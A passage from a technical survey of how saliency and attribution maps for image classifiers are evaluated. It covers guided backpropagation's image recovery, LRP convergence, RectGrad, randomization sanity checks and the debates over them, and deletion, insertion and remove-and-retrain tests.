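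The argument that guided backpropagation loses the class in trained networks is less rigorous than the calculation for random ones. Nie and colleagues found that the weights leading into two randomly chosen units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer had almost the same distribution. They infer that tracing any unit of that layer back to the pixels gives almost the same picture. The chosen class would then only change how these pictures are weighted in an average, so the map would look almost the same for every class. The inference does not strictly follow, because two units can have the same distribution of weights arranged quite differently. The evidence for the conclusion is mostly experimental, including the finding that random weights in the fully connected layers left the maps almost unchanged.

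### Asking about a different class

The most direct experiment keeps the network and the image fixed and changes only the class. If a map explains the network's score for "tabby", the map for an unrelated class should usually look different. Nie and colleagues ran this experiment on 10,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each image, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the maps. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both the random and the trained VGG-16.

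Failing this test is strong evidence against a method. The two logits are different functions of the image, so a method that produces the same map for both cannot be showing how either was computed. Two maps can legitimately match when the same evidence supports both classes, as with the grass that counted equally towards horse and cow, but such cases cannot explain near-identical maps across thousands of random pairs.

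Passing the test means much less than failing it, because a program that printed fresh noise for each class would also score very well. The plain gradient's large distances in the random network are similar, at least for the viewer, since that network had learned nothing about any class. An explanation of a class score must be sensitive to the class, but this is a weak requirement.

In a second experiment, Nie and colleagues changed the network's decision while barely altering the image. They added a tiny perturbation, calculated from the network's gradient, to a photograph of a panda, and VGG-16 then classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps still showed the same panda, as one would expect from methods that copy the image.

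The experiment is weaker evidence for the plain gradient than it looks. Plain gradients fluctuate sharply between near-identical images, which is why SmoothGrad averages them. Some of the change in the panda's map might therefore have occurred without any change of class. A useful comparison would be a random perturbation of the same size that left the classification as "panda".

Criticism of guided backpropagation has not lessened since. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey used it as their example of an altered backward rule that fails basic checks.

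### Later layers that stop counting

Guided backpropagation belongs to a family of methods that replace the gradient with a custom backward rule. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) examined eight of them and found that seven produced maps largely independent of the network's later layers. Those layers turn general visual features into a decision, so a map that doesn't depend on them can't explain the decision.

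The reason differs from the one for guided backpropagation and is clearest in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the value of the logit and divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it. Under one popular rule, which Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop also use, only inputs that contributed positively receive relevance, in proportion to their contributions. Each step toward the input therefore multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries.

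Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40 per cent to the other. One class starts with all its relevance on the first unit, (1, 0), and another with all of it on the second, (0, 1).

| Layers passed | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
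| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers the two classes have almost the same relevance, and further layers bring them closer. Sixt and colleagues proved that, with a few exceptions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix that maps every starting vector to the same direction. The choice of class then changes only the overall scale of the map, and that difference disappears when software adjusts the brightness for display.

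Negative entries can prevent this. If the first unit receives −0.4 from the second instead of 0.4, the two classes become (0.6, 0.4) and (−0.4, 0.6) after one layer. These vectors are at right angles, as the starting vectors were, and remain so through any number of such layers. But a few negative entries are not enough. A common variant of LRP that includes negative contributions but gives positive ones twice the weight still converged.

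Because the theorem concerns infinite products, Sixt and colleagues measured what happens in a network with 16 layers. They sent two random relevance vectors backward from a late layer and calculated the cosine of the angle between them at each step, where 1 means the same direction. For most of the altered rules, the cosine reached at least 0.99. They also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

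DeepLIFT was the only method with an altered rule that did not converge. It explains the difference between the logit for the actual image and the logit for a reference image, such as a blurred copy. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues blocked that exchange, DeepLIFT converged like the rest, which is good evidence that they had found the right cause. The matrix argument does not cover DeconvNet, guided backpropagation and a newer method called RectGrad, because they delete signals according to their sign. For these methods, Sixt and colleagues point to the image recovery that Nie and colleagues had described.

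Other researchers had already noticed that some of these maps did not change with the class, and had proposed repairs. One repair subtracts a map for all the other classes. Another uses a different rule in the last few layers. According to Sixt and colleagues, such changes can make the maps differ between classes without fixing the convergence. With the second repair on VGG-16, for example, changing the class could brighten or dim whole areas of the map, but it could not change which details appeared within an area. A method can therefore pass a class-sensitivity test because its coarse shading changes, even though its fine detail, the part that viewers find convincing, still comes from the early layers.

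Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed that the maps ignore the decision because viewers could easily blame the network for a strange map. The usual test images also contain a single object each, so a map that always marks the object looks right. They add that the networks may not rely on outlines, which these maps tend to emphasise. In earlier experiments by other researchers, networks classified an image with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant as an elephant.

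They allow that losing the later layers might be harmless for some purposes. Signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan are local and low-level, and they affect the whole brain, so there may be no competing evidence to confuse in the map. That defence depends on already knowing which kind of feature matters, so it would not help a developer who wanted to find out whether the network was using something else in the scan.

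### RectGrad, an attempt to keep the sharpness

Aware of Nie and colleagues' result, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) tried in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* to keep the clear pictures while restoring their connection to the decision. They believed that plain gradient maps are noisy because irrelevant features pass through the network's ReLUs along with the relevant ones, so their method, Rectified Gradient (RectGrad), filters the backward signal at every layer. If a is a unit's output in the forward pass and R is the backward signal reaching it, RectGrad passes R on when a × R is greater than a threshold τ, and passes zero otherwise.

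The product a × R estimates how much the unit contributed to the logit. The threshold τ is a percentile of these products in each layer, and in most of the paper's comparisons only the top 2 per cent passed. With τ = 0, RectGrad is the same as guided backpropagation multiplied by the input, apart from a final step that removes negative scores. In practice, the two stay nearly the same up to about the 80th percentile, because most units in a ReLU network are off, which keeps the threshold close to zero.

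RectGrad still recovers the image in the random network, although Kim and colleagues argued that it avoids image recovery because the proof for guided backpropagation does not apply to it. Their argument was that the product a × R does not follow a normal distribution and that the threshold varies from layer to layer, but recovery in the random network does not depend on either property. For the patch (0.6, 0.8), a is the filter's part along the patch and R is the class weight. RectGrad keeps a filter if a × R is large enough, and a and R are both positive for every filter it keeps. The part of the filter at right angles to the patch plays no role in the choice and still averages to zero, so the sum points along the patch for any class and any threshold. A high threshold leaves fewer filters to average over and favours strong patches, which would give a sparser and rougher picture of the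 same image.

Their experiments were more encouraging. On images altered to fool the network, as with the panda, RectGrad's maps often changed a lot. They also blanked out the highest-ranked pixels in every image and trained a new classifier on what was left. A lower score is better, and RectGrad scored 0.539, against 0.550 for guided backpropagation and 0.556 for a random ranking. It had a larger advantage when they blanked out the lowest-ranked pixels instead, scoring 0.338 against 0.444 for a random ranking.

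Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, then tested RectGrad by changing only the class. One test, adapted from *There and Back Again* (2020), correlates the maps for an image's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes. Their version compares the pattern of edges in the two maps. They used VGG-16 and a set of everyday photographs.

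The other was a pointing game on photographs containing several kinds of object. The method makes a map for each kind present and scores a hit if the map's brightest point lies on an object of that kind. In a restricted version, the map for the top-scoring class is used for every kind. If accuracy hardly falls, the separate maps all had their brightest points in much the same place.

| Method | Correlation between classes | Pointing accuracy, a map per class (%) | Pointing accuracy, one map for all (%) |
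|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| RectGrad | 0.99 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| RectGrad, both signs | 0.72 | 59.5 | 53.8 |
| LRP, positive shares only | 0.99 | 50.6 | 50.0 |
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 52.7 | 45.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 74.1 | 48.9 |

On this evidence, RectGrad did no better than the method it was meant to repair. The results contradict those of Kim and colleagues less directly than they seem to. Altering an image changes which units are active throughout the network, so a map can respond to those changes without responding to the choice of class. When most images show a single object, a map that marks the object will include useful pixels whichever class the user chooses. The two groups also used different networks. Still, changing only the class is the cleaner test of whether a map explains a class score.

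For the "both signs" row, Khakzar and colleagues changed the rule slightly, letting a signal pass if the *size* of a × R exceeded the threshold, whether the product was positive or negative. This made RectGrad noticeably more sensitive to the class. Kim and colleagues had considered a very similar rule and rejected it. In their example, the score is a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ and the inputs are (3, 2, 1, 0), so the contributions are 3, 20, −100 and 0. The rule with both signs selects the third input, which works against the class, but they wanted the second. Their preference is defensible for a map of supporting evidence, although removing the third input would change the score most. They also rejected the rule because its pictures often missed the distinctive parts of the object or highlighted the background. They therefore relied partly on visual plausibility when they rejected a rule close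 to the one that later did better on class sensitivity.

A modified version of Grad-CAM has the same problem, although it is not a pixel-level method. The original Grad-CAM adds up its feature maps before removing negative values, so evidence for and against a class can cancel wherever both occur. Khakzar and colleagues instead took absolute values before the sum. The correlation between maps for different classes rose from 0.03 to 0.69, and the maps marked the objects of both classes in the picture. When they applied the modified version to earlier layers, the correlation reached 0.94 to 0.99, and the maps showed finer edges that a viewer could easily mistake for a more precise explanation.

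These comparisons do not show that the plain gradient is a reliable alternative. Its correlation of 0.44 is far from zero, and Khakzar and colleagues noted that for many images its maps also seemed much the same for every class. They did not resolve the conflict between this observation and earlier reports that the gradient is sensitive to class.

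## Changing the network and watching the map: randomization tests

Changing the class shows whether a map depends on which score it is meant to explain. A more drastic experiment keeps the image and the class but replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers. In the horse photograph, training set the weights that determine whether the network relies on the animal or the watermark. If a method produces the same map with random weights, the map cannot have shown what the network learned.

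*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a set of tests. The idea comes from statistics, where a randomization test compares a real result with results from scrambled data.

### Three ways to erase what a network has learned

In *cascading randomization*, the tester replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, starting with the last layer and working back toward the input until no learned weights remain, and computes a new map after each step. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 steps on Inception v3, a deep ImageNet classifier, and layer by layer on smaller networks.

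*Independent randomization* scrambles one layer at a time and leaves the trained weights everywhere else. It shows which layers a map depends on.

*Data randomization* instead trains a new network on images whose labels have been shuffled, so that a handwritten 3 may be labelled a 7. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on small networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They continued training until the network gave the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of the training images. Such a network has memorised its examples and does no better than chance on new ones. If its maps match those of a network trained on the true labels, the method does not depend on the real relationship between images and labels.

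All three tests need a measure of how similar two maps are, and Adebayo and colleagues used four. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order in which two maps rank the pixels and are about 0 for unrelated orders. One uses signed scores and the other uses absolute values, which treat evidence for and against the class alike. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches by their average, their spread and how far they vary together. The fourth correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps. When they compared real gradient maps with noise, all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero, so a high value indicates a resemblance.

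### Which maps changed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random, so Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Their maps hardly changed on any of the networks, even when every weight was random. For a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray, the guided backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from that of a random network. These results agree with the theory of image recovery.

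For a photograph of a bird, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed a recognisable bird after many blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. SSIM, the edge measure and the rank correlation of absolute values also stayed fairly high, but the rank correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Whether Grad-CAM passed also depended on the measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed among the highest, close to that of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and coarse, which may explain some of its high SSIM.

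When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the maps from the gradient and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and those from Grad-CAM became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign while the shape of the digit remained. The network had learned nothing general about digits, yet Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

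### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no network and no training data, so it cannot explain a classification. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with attribution maps for the same photographs and found a striking resemblance. The most similar maps came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the same methods whose maps had barely changed under randomization. The edge detector also marked parts of the object that seemed relevant to the class, and the researchers pointed out that a viewer who already expects those parts to matter could mistake the lines for an explanation.

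Adebayo and colleagues traced part of the resemblance to the structure of convolutional networks, using a network with a single 3 by 3 filter. The network applies the filter at every position, passes each result through a ReLU and adds up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel is then the sum of the filter weights for those neighbouring positions where the ReLU is on. In an even patch of sky, the ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same value. At the outline of a bird, some are on and others off, so the values differ and the outline shows up in the map. This happens with a random filter as well as a trained one. They only conjectured that something similar happens in deep networks.

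### Why multiplying by the input preserves the outline

Gradient times input keeps the object's shape for a simpler reason, as a four-pixel example shows. The image is (0, 0, 3, 3), a bright object on a black background, and a linear network has weights (2, −1, 1, −2). We then replace the weights with (−1, 2, −2, 1).

| | Original weights | Replaced weights | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain gradient** | (2, −1, 1, −2) | (−1, 2, −2, 1) | −0.6 |
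| **Gradient times input, signed** | (0, 0, 3, −6) | (0, 0, −6, 3) | −1 |
| **Gradient times input, absolute** | (0, 0, 3, 6) | (0, 0, 6, 3) | 0.78 |

The two black pixels score zero whatever their weights, so the bright pixels always rank above them in absolute value. Ranked from lowest to highest, with ties sharing a rank, the absolute scores are (1.5, 1.5, 3, 4) and (1.5, 1.5, 4, 3), which gives a rank correlation of 0.78. Other weights would give either 0.78 or 1, unless the two bright pixels tied. The absolute map therefore looks stable even though each bright pixel has switched between supporting the class and opposing it.

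The signed correlation of −1 comes from this particular choice of weights. For random weights, the average correlation is about zero, because any set of weights is as likely as the same set with all signs reversed, and reversing them flips the sign of the correlation.

The dispute over absolute values began with an earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which compared attributions by their absolute values. In a note about that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) objected that nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black, and integrated gradients with a black baseline gives those pixels a score of zero for any network. They showed that setting the same half of the positions to zero in two vectors of random positive numbers is enough to give them a rank correlation above 0.8.

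When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and randomized networks' maps fell to about 0.4. Multiplying the digit by random numbers gave a similar result, 0.424, because brighter pixels still tend to get larger scores. With signed scores, the correlation fell to zero. They concluded that the method had seemed insensitive because of the choice of baseline and because signs were ignored, but they did not claim to have shown that it was trustworthy.

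Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested the explanation by removing the multiplication from integrated gradients. Without it, the maps for Inception looked random from the third step of the cascade, and their SSIM was almost half that of the usual version. They then tried both versions on BERT, a language model they had trained to recognise positive and negative film reviews, and both changed with the weights. A language model represents each word by a long list of numbers, and researchers usually add up the scores across that list, so positive and negative scores cancel and the input's shape is not visible in the result.

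Integrated gradients can therefore depend on the weights even though its maps hardly seem to. The zeros for black pixels are also correct by the method's own standard, since replacing black with black changes nothing. But someone looking only at the map's brightness would see the animal whether the network was trained or random. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication, which would show a developer how much of the map comes from the photograph.

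### What a pass and a failure establish

If a method gives the same map whatever the network's weights are, the map cannot show how the network learned to make its decisions. It may still reflect the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues accept that this could be useful for some purposes, but it does not help in finding out whether a horse classifier relies on a watermark.

A map that changes when the network is randomized may still be wrong. A method that generated new random noise for each map would pass these tests, just as it would pass a test of class sensitivity. A method would also pass if it marked the horse for the trained network and scattered dots for the random one, even if the trained network had relied on the watermark. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the tests necessary but not sufficient. Adebayo and colleagues presented them as checks to run before using a method, not as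 a final verdict on any existing one.

Failing a randomization test is less conclusive in practice than in principle, because a tester tries only a few networks, tasks and images. Two maps can also match because both networks respond to the same object.

### When the task leaves only one thing to highlight

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that a method can produce similar maps for a trained and a random network and still describe both correctly. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, while the trained network relies on it to give the answer. The same could happen with ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object. The task influences both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses, so it confounds the comparison.

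They built tasks in which a correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each handwritten digit. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition, each to 99 per cent accuracy. The first network's maps highlighted the digit and the second's highlighted the shape, and both differed visibly from a random network's maps. This was true for both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient.

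In another task, Yona and Greenfeld joined two small ImageNet photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon. Only one of the two came from a group of classes that determined the label. After training, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the espresso. Both methods highlighted both halves when the network was random or had been trained only on ordinary ImageNet. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the randomization test gave no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation, and that it might be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

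Their experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. Training can teach the filters to ignore a baboon, and the map then omits it. However, they compared different networks, not different classes within one network. A developer asking why a network classified an image as "horse" and not "cow" needs a map that is sensitive to the class, which guided backpropagation had not produced in earlier tests. Their evidence also consists mainly of example maps judged by eye, although the constructed tasks made it possible to know where the relevant features were.

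The result also depends on the type of network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested three networks that find and label several objects in a photograph. They scored the changes in the maps by visual criteria, such as whether the texture changed and whether the map still looked like an edge drawing. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on the detector EfficientDet-D0 but 1 on Faster R-CNN. It scored high on EfficientDet-D0 because that network contains no ReLUs, which leaves guided backpropagation with nothing to alter and makes it the same as the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which also kept the SSIM high. The study used only 15 images, but it shows why a pass or a failure on one network does not carry over to another.

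### Noise and the order of the layers

The most technical criticism comes from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them had helped to develop LRP, which did badly in the randomization test. They had noticed that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP ranked below gradient methods in that test, but well above them in a test that blurs the highlighted regions and measures how far the class score falls.

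One reason is that the test rewards noise. Part of the SSIM formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, two patches with a covariance of 0.8 score about 0.80, while two unrelated patches of noise score 0.005. Plain gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so they can change greatly under randomization without being any more faithful. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test cannot separate the effect of the random weights from the amount of noise in the method.

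Another reason concerns the order of randomization. When the top layers are random but the lower ones are still trained, the network computes g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained part and g the random part. If φ ignores a pixel, no choice of g can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map must leave that pixel blank before and after randomization. In one experiment on VGG-16, everything above the twelfth layer was randomized. Lake surfaces and grass stayed irrelevant, while the outlines of a fish and a golf flagstick stayed relevant.

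Strong activations in φ also tend to remain influential. If one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, and contributes positively to a unit in the first random layer, the chance that the weaker group contributes at least as much is only about 3 per cent. In networks with skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer, even the output may change little. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of such a network, the logits before and after were clearly correlated, so a faithful map should have stayed partly the same.

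These arguments are convincing reasons not to rank methods by how quickly their maps change. They are a weaker defense of a method whose maps stay similar after the whole network is randomized, because no trained φ remains to explain the similarity. Binder and colleagues accept the basic requirement that changing the weights should change the explanation, but they would use the test only to detect whether it changes, not to choose between two methods whose explanations both change.

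### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove both problems. Their "smooth" version of the test averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparison, and randomizes the layers from the input upwards. Averaging made gradient methods look more stable under randomization, as expected if noise had helped them before. It hardly affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, so noise does not account for most of it.

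Their "efficient" version does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in each map into 100 bins and calculates the entropy, ξ = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of pixels in each bin. Entropy is low when most pixels fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly. The result is the relative increase after all the weights become random:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained.

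If the entropy rises from 2 to 3, the method scores 0.5. The reasoning is that a random network's output is less informative, so its map should be more disordered. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad in this version of the test, the reverse of the original finding.

That reversal does not vindicate guided backpropagation, because the bins record how many pixels have each score but not where those pixels are. If randomization moved every high score from the horse to the sky, the entropy would stay the same and the method would score zero, even though the map had changed completely. Hedström and colleagues also included random maps as a control. These usually scored worst, but Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one version of LRP scored lower in some settings.

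They checked the tests by asking whether scores and rankings stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored 0.52 to 0.69 across the networks and groups of methods, the smooth version 0.53 to 0.69, and the efficient version 0.55 to 0.74. The smooth and efficient versions scored higher than the original in most settings, but often by less than the variation between runs. Every attribution method's maps changed to some degree under randomization, so all the methods passed the simple yes-or-no test. Adebayo and colleagues had judged that guided backpropagation failed because its maps did not change *substantially*, and nobody has settled how much change is enough.

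### How researchers use the test now

The test is still common. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, classes it as a measure of fidelity and lists versions that randomize whole networks, single layers, or successive layers in either order. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten layers chosen at random and treats a larger change in the map as better, which is the kind of scoring by degree that Binder and colleagues advised against. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) mentions their criticism and uses the test only as a supplementary diagnostic. It randomizes the last three layers of VGG-16 and reports that some versions of its method produce more stable maps, and so do worse on the test.

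Several studies from 2026 show that the choice of similarity measure can still determine the result. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical images, one method's maps before and after full randomization had a cosine similarity of 0.963. Yet the two maps' patch rankings were negatively correlated, and their top tenths of patches overlapped by 10.9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, (10, 11) and (11, 10) score 0.995 even though they rank the two patches in opposite orders.

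*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth's weather and climate, avoids Spearman correlation because so many of its scores are almost zero, the same problem Sundararajan and Taly had found with black pixels. It repeats the randomization with five sets of weights and also compares the maps from both the trained and the random models with the input. Comparing maps with the input would be useful for photographs too, because it directly measures how much of a map copies the picture.

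Other studies separate what a network has learned from what its architecture contributes. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examines networks that plan delivery routes. For one design, removing the stop with the highest attribution score changed the decision only about 1.7 times as often in the trained network as in a random one, compared with at least 3.5 times for the other designs. The paper concludes that part of the first design's attribution comes from its architecture. *GeoXplain* (2026) randomized a weather model and found that the maps faded to almost nothing. It treats this as a check that the software works, not as proof that the maps are scientifically valid.

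A map can also look the same after the calculation behind it has changed. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes LRP and gradient methods as sets of weighted paths from the output back to the pixels, and measures the distance between the paths of a trained network and those of a randomized one. The paths can differ clearly even when the resulting maps look alike. This shows that the method responds to the weights, but a user who sees only the map cannot see the difference.

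Researchers now apply the same reasoning beyond attribution maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper reports similar false findings from methods that examine a network's internal units and circuits, including apparent information about sentiment in a language model with random weights. It proposes treating the random network as a null hypothesis and reporting a finding only if it is stronger in the trained network. It calls this "a low bar" and suggests further comparisons with networks in which only one block is random or that are only partly trained, to find out which stage of learning an explanation depends on.

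## Removing and restoring the highlighted pixels

Randomizing a network's weights can expose an attribution method that ignores them, but not one that responds to the weights and still marks the wrong pixels. To find that kind of method, a tester can keep the weights fixed and change the marked pixels. If the classifier relied on the horse, covering the horse should lower the horse probability more than covering the same amount of grass.

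Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko turned this idea into two scores in *RISE* (2018) because they wanted a measure that didn't need human judges. For the *deletion score*, the tester replaces the pixels in batches, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the class probability against the share of pixels removed. The score is the area under that curve, and a low score is good because it means the probability fell sharply early on. For the *insertion score*, the tester starts with every pixel replaced and restores the originals in the same order, so a high score is good.

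### Both scores on four patches

Suppose the horse photograph consists of four patches: head, body, watermark and grass. With all four blank, the network gives "horse" a probability of 0.1. Restoring the head, the body or both adds 0.6. Restoring the watermark adds 0.2 and restoring the grass adds nothing, so the probability for the whole photograph is 0.9.

Map A ranks the patches in the order head, body, watermark, grass. Map B ranks them in the order head, watermark, body, grass. The table gives the probability after each step.

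| | Start | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Map A, deletion** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| **Map B, deletion** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| **Map A, insertion** | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| **Map B, insertion** | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image and adds a quarter of the average of the values at its start and end. Map A's deletion score is therefore (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.45.

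Map A wins on deletion and map B on insertion. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) describes deletion as a test of necessity and insertion as a test of sufficiency. The two can conflict, as they did in the earlier horse model, and the conflict can be large in practice. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) compared many attribution methods on ImageNet photographs. On the VGG16 classifier, integrated gradients had the best deletion score, 0.039, but the worst insertion score, 0.098. Grad-CAM scored 0.102 on deletion and 0.453 on insertion.

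In the four-patch example, a random order gives 0.625 on both scores, averaged over all 24 possible orders. The two averages must match because removing a random quarter of an image leaves the same kind of picture as restoring a random three quarters, provided that the tester fills the gaps the same way both times.

### What to put in place of a missing pixel

A network needs a number for every pixel, so the tester has to replace the pixels that are removed. Common replacements, or baselines, are black, the average colour and a blurred copy of the photograph. A black baseline leaves pixels that were already black unchanged. A flat patch of any colour can introduce edges that were not in the photograph. A blurred copy avoids hard edges but keeps the colours and rough shapes, which may be enough for the network to recognise the object.

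The choice of baseline can change the scores considerably. Zhang and McMillan made and scored maps for the same 500 photographs with a constant baseline and a blurred one. Switching from the constant baseline to the blurred one raised one method's insertion score from 0.487 to 0.628 and another's from 0.682 to 0.888. An insertion score of 0.6 therefore means little unless the baseline is known.

A more serious objection is that a half-erased photograph does not resemble anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ImageNet classifier was right on 76.68 per cent of ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy dropped to 0.5 per cent. But a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached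 63.53 per cent. Most of the information was still there, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images. A good deletion score may therefore mean that the map highlighted the evidence, or only that it highlighted pixels whose replacement makes the image unlike the training data.

### Training a new network on the damaged images

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called remove and retrain (ROAR). The tester ranks the pixels of every training and test image by attribution score, replaces the top-ranked share with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The new network learns that the fill colour carries no information. If its accuracy is still low, the removed pixels must have held information that the rest of the image did not, so a large drop in accuracy counts in the map's favour. Kim and colleagues' retraining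 experiment with RectGrad was a test of this kind.

Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR on 18 attribution procedures and three collections of photographs, training five networks for each setting. Without retraining, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all appeared to work. With retraining, removing their top-ranked pixels reduced accuracy less than removing random ones, at every level from 10 to 90 per cent. None of the three beat a simple edge filter, and SmoothGrad did no better than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that averages the squares of the noisy scores and one that takes their variance, did far better than random. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports similar results on small photographs. When pixels were removed according to integrated gradients or guided backpropagation,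 a retrained classifier kept its accuracy until 70 per cent of them were gone.

However, ROAR no longer tests the network that produced the maps. Suppose the horse classifier relied entirely on the watermark, and a faithful map marked it. ROAR erases the watermark from every photograph, the new network learns to recognise horses instead, and accuracy hardly changes. The faithful map scores poorly because the data contained another way to find the answer. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model and that redundant information can hide the effect of a removal. They measure accuracy at several levels of removal to find the point where no copy of the information remains. In this example, accuracy would fall only once the horse was removed too, which would not show how much the first network relied on the watermark. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more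 an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features.

An artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to defend retraining also shows that retraining can hide the original model's dependence on the removed features. Each data point has 16 features. Four carry a weak signal, and all 16 contain a much stronger shared disturbance in differing amounts. The researchers removed the 12 features without signal first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it did not fall until they began removing the informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining gave a good score to a worthless ranking.

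But a linear model fitted to such data will generally give the other 12 features non-zero weights, because they help to subtract the shared disturbance, like the suppressor in Haufe and colleagues' example, the background patch. The original model depended on these features, so its accuracy fell when they were removed. The retrained model could cancel the disturbance using only the four informative features. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed the original model's dependence on the 12 features, and ROAR correctly located the signal in the other four.

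### Why blurred maps do well

A second problem with ROAR is that its results depend on the shape of the removed area. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two removal methods that use no network, erasing scattered pixels and erasing a single random rectangle. With half of each bird photograph erased, retrained networks reached 71 per cent accuracy after scattered removal and 28 per cent after a rectangle was removed. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so the pixels left after scattered removal preserve most of the picture, while a rectangle can cover the whole bird.

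Song and colleagues then blurred existing attribution maps before testing them. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though often only slightly. It also helped in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant meant to remove some of ROAR's distortions. Among unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in retrained accuracy.

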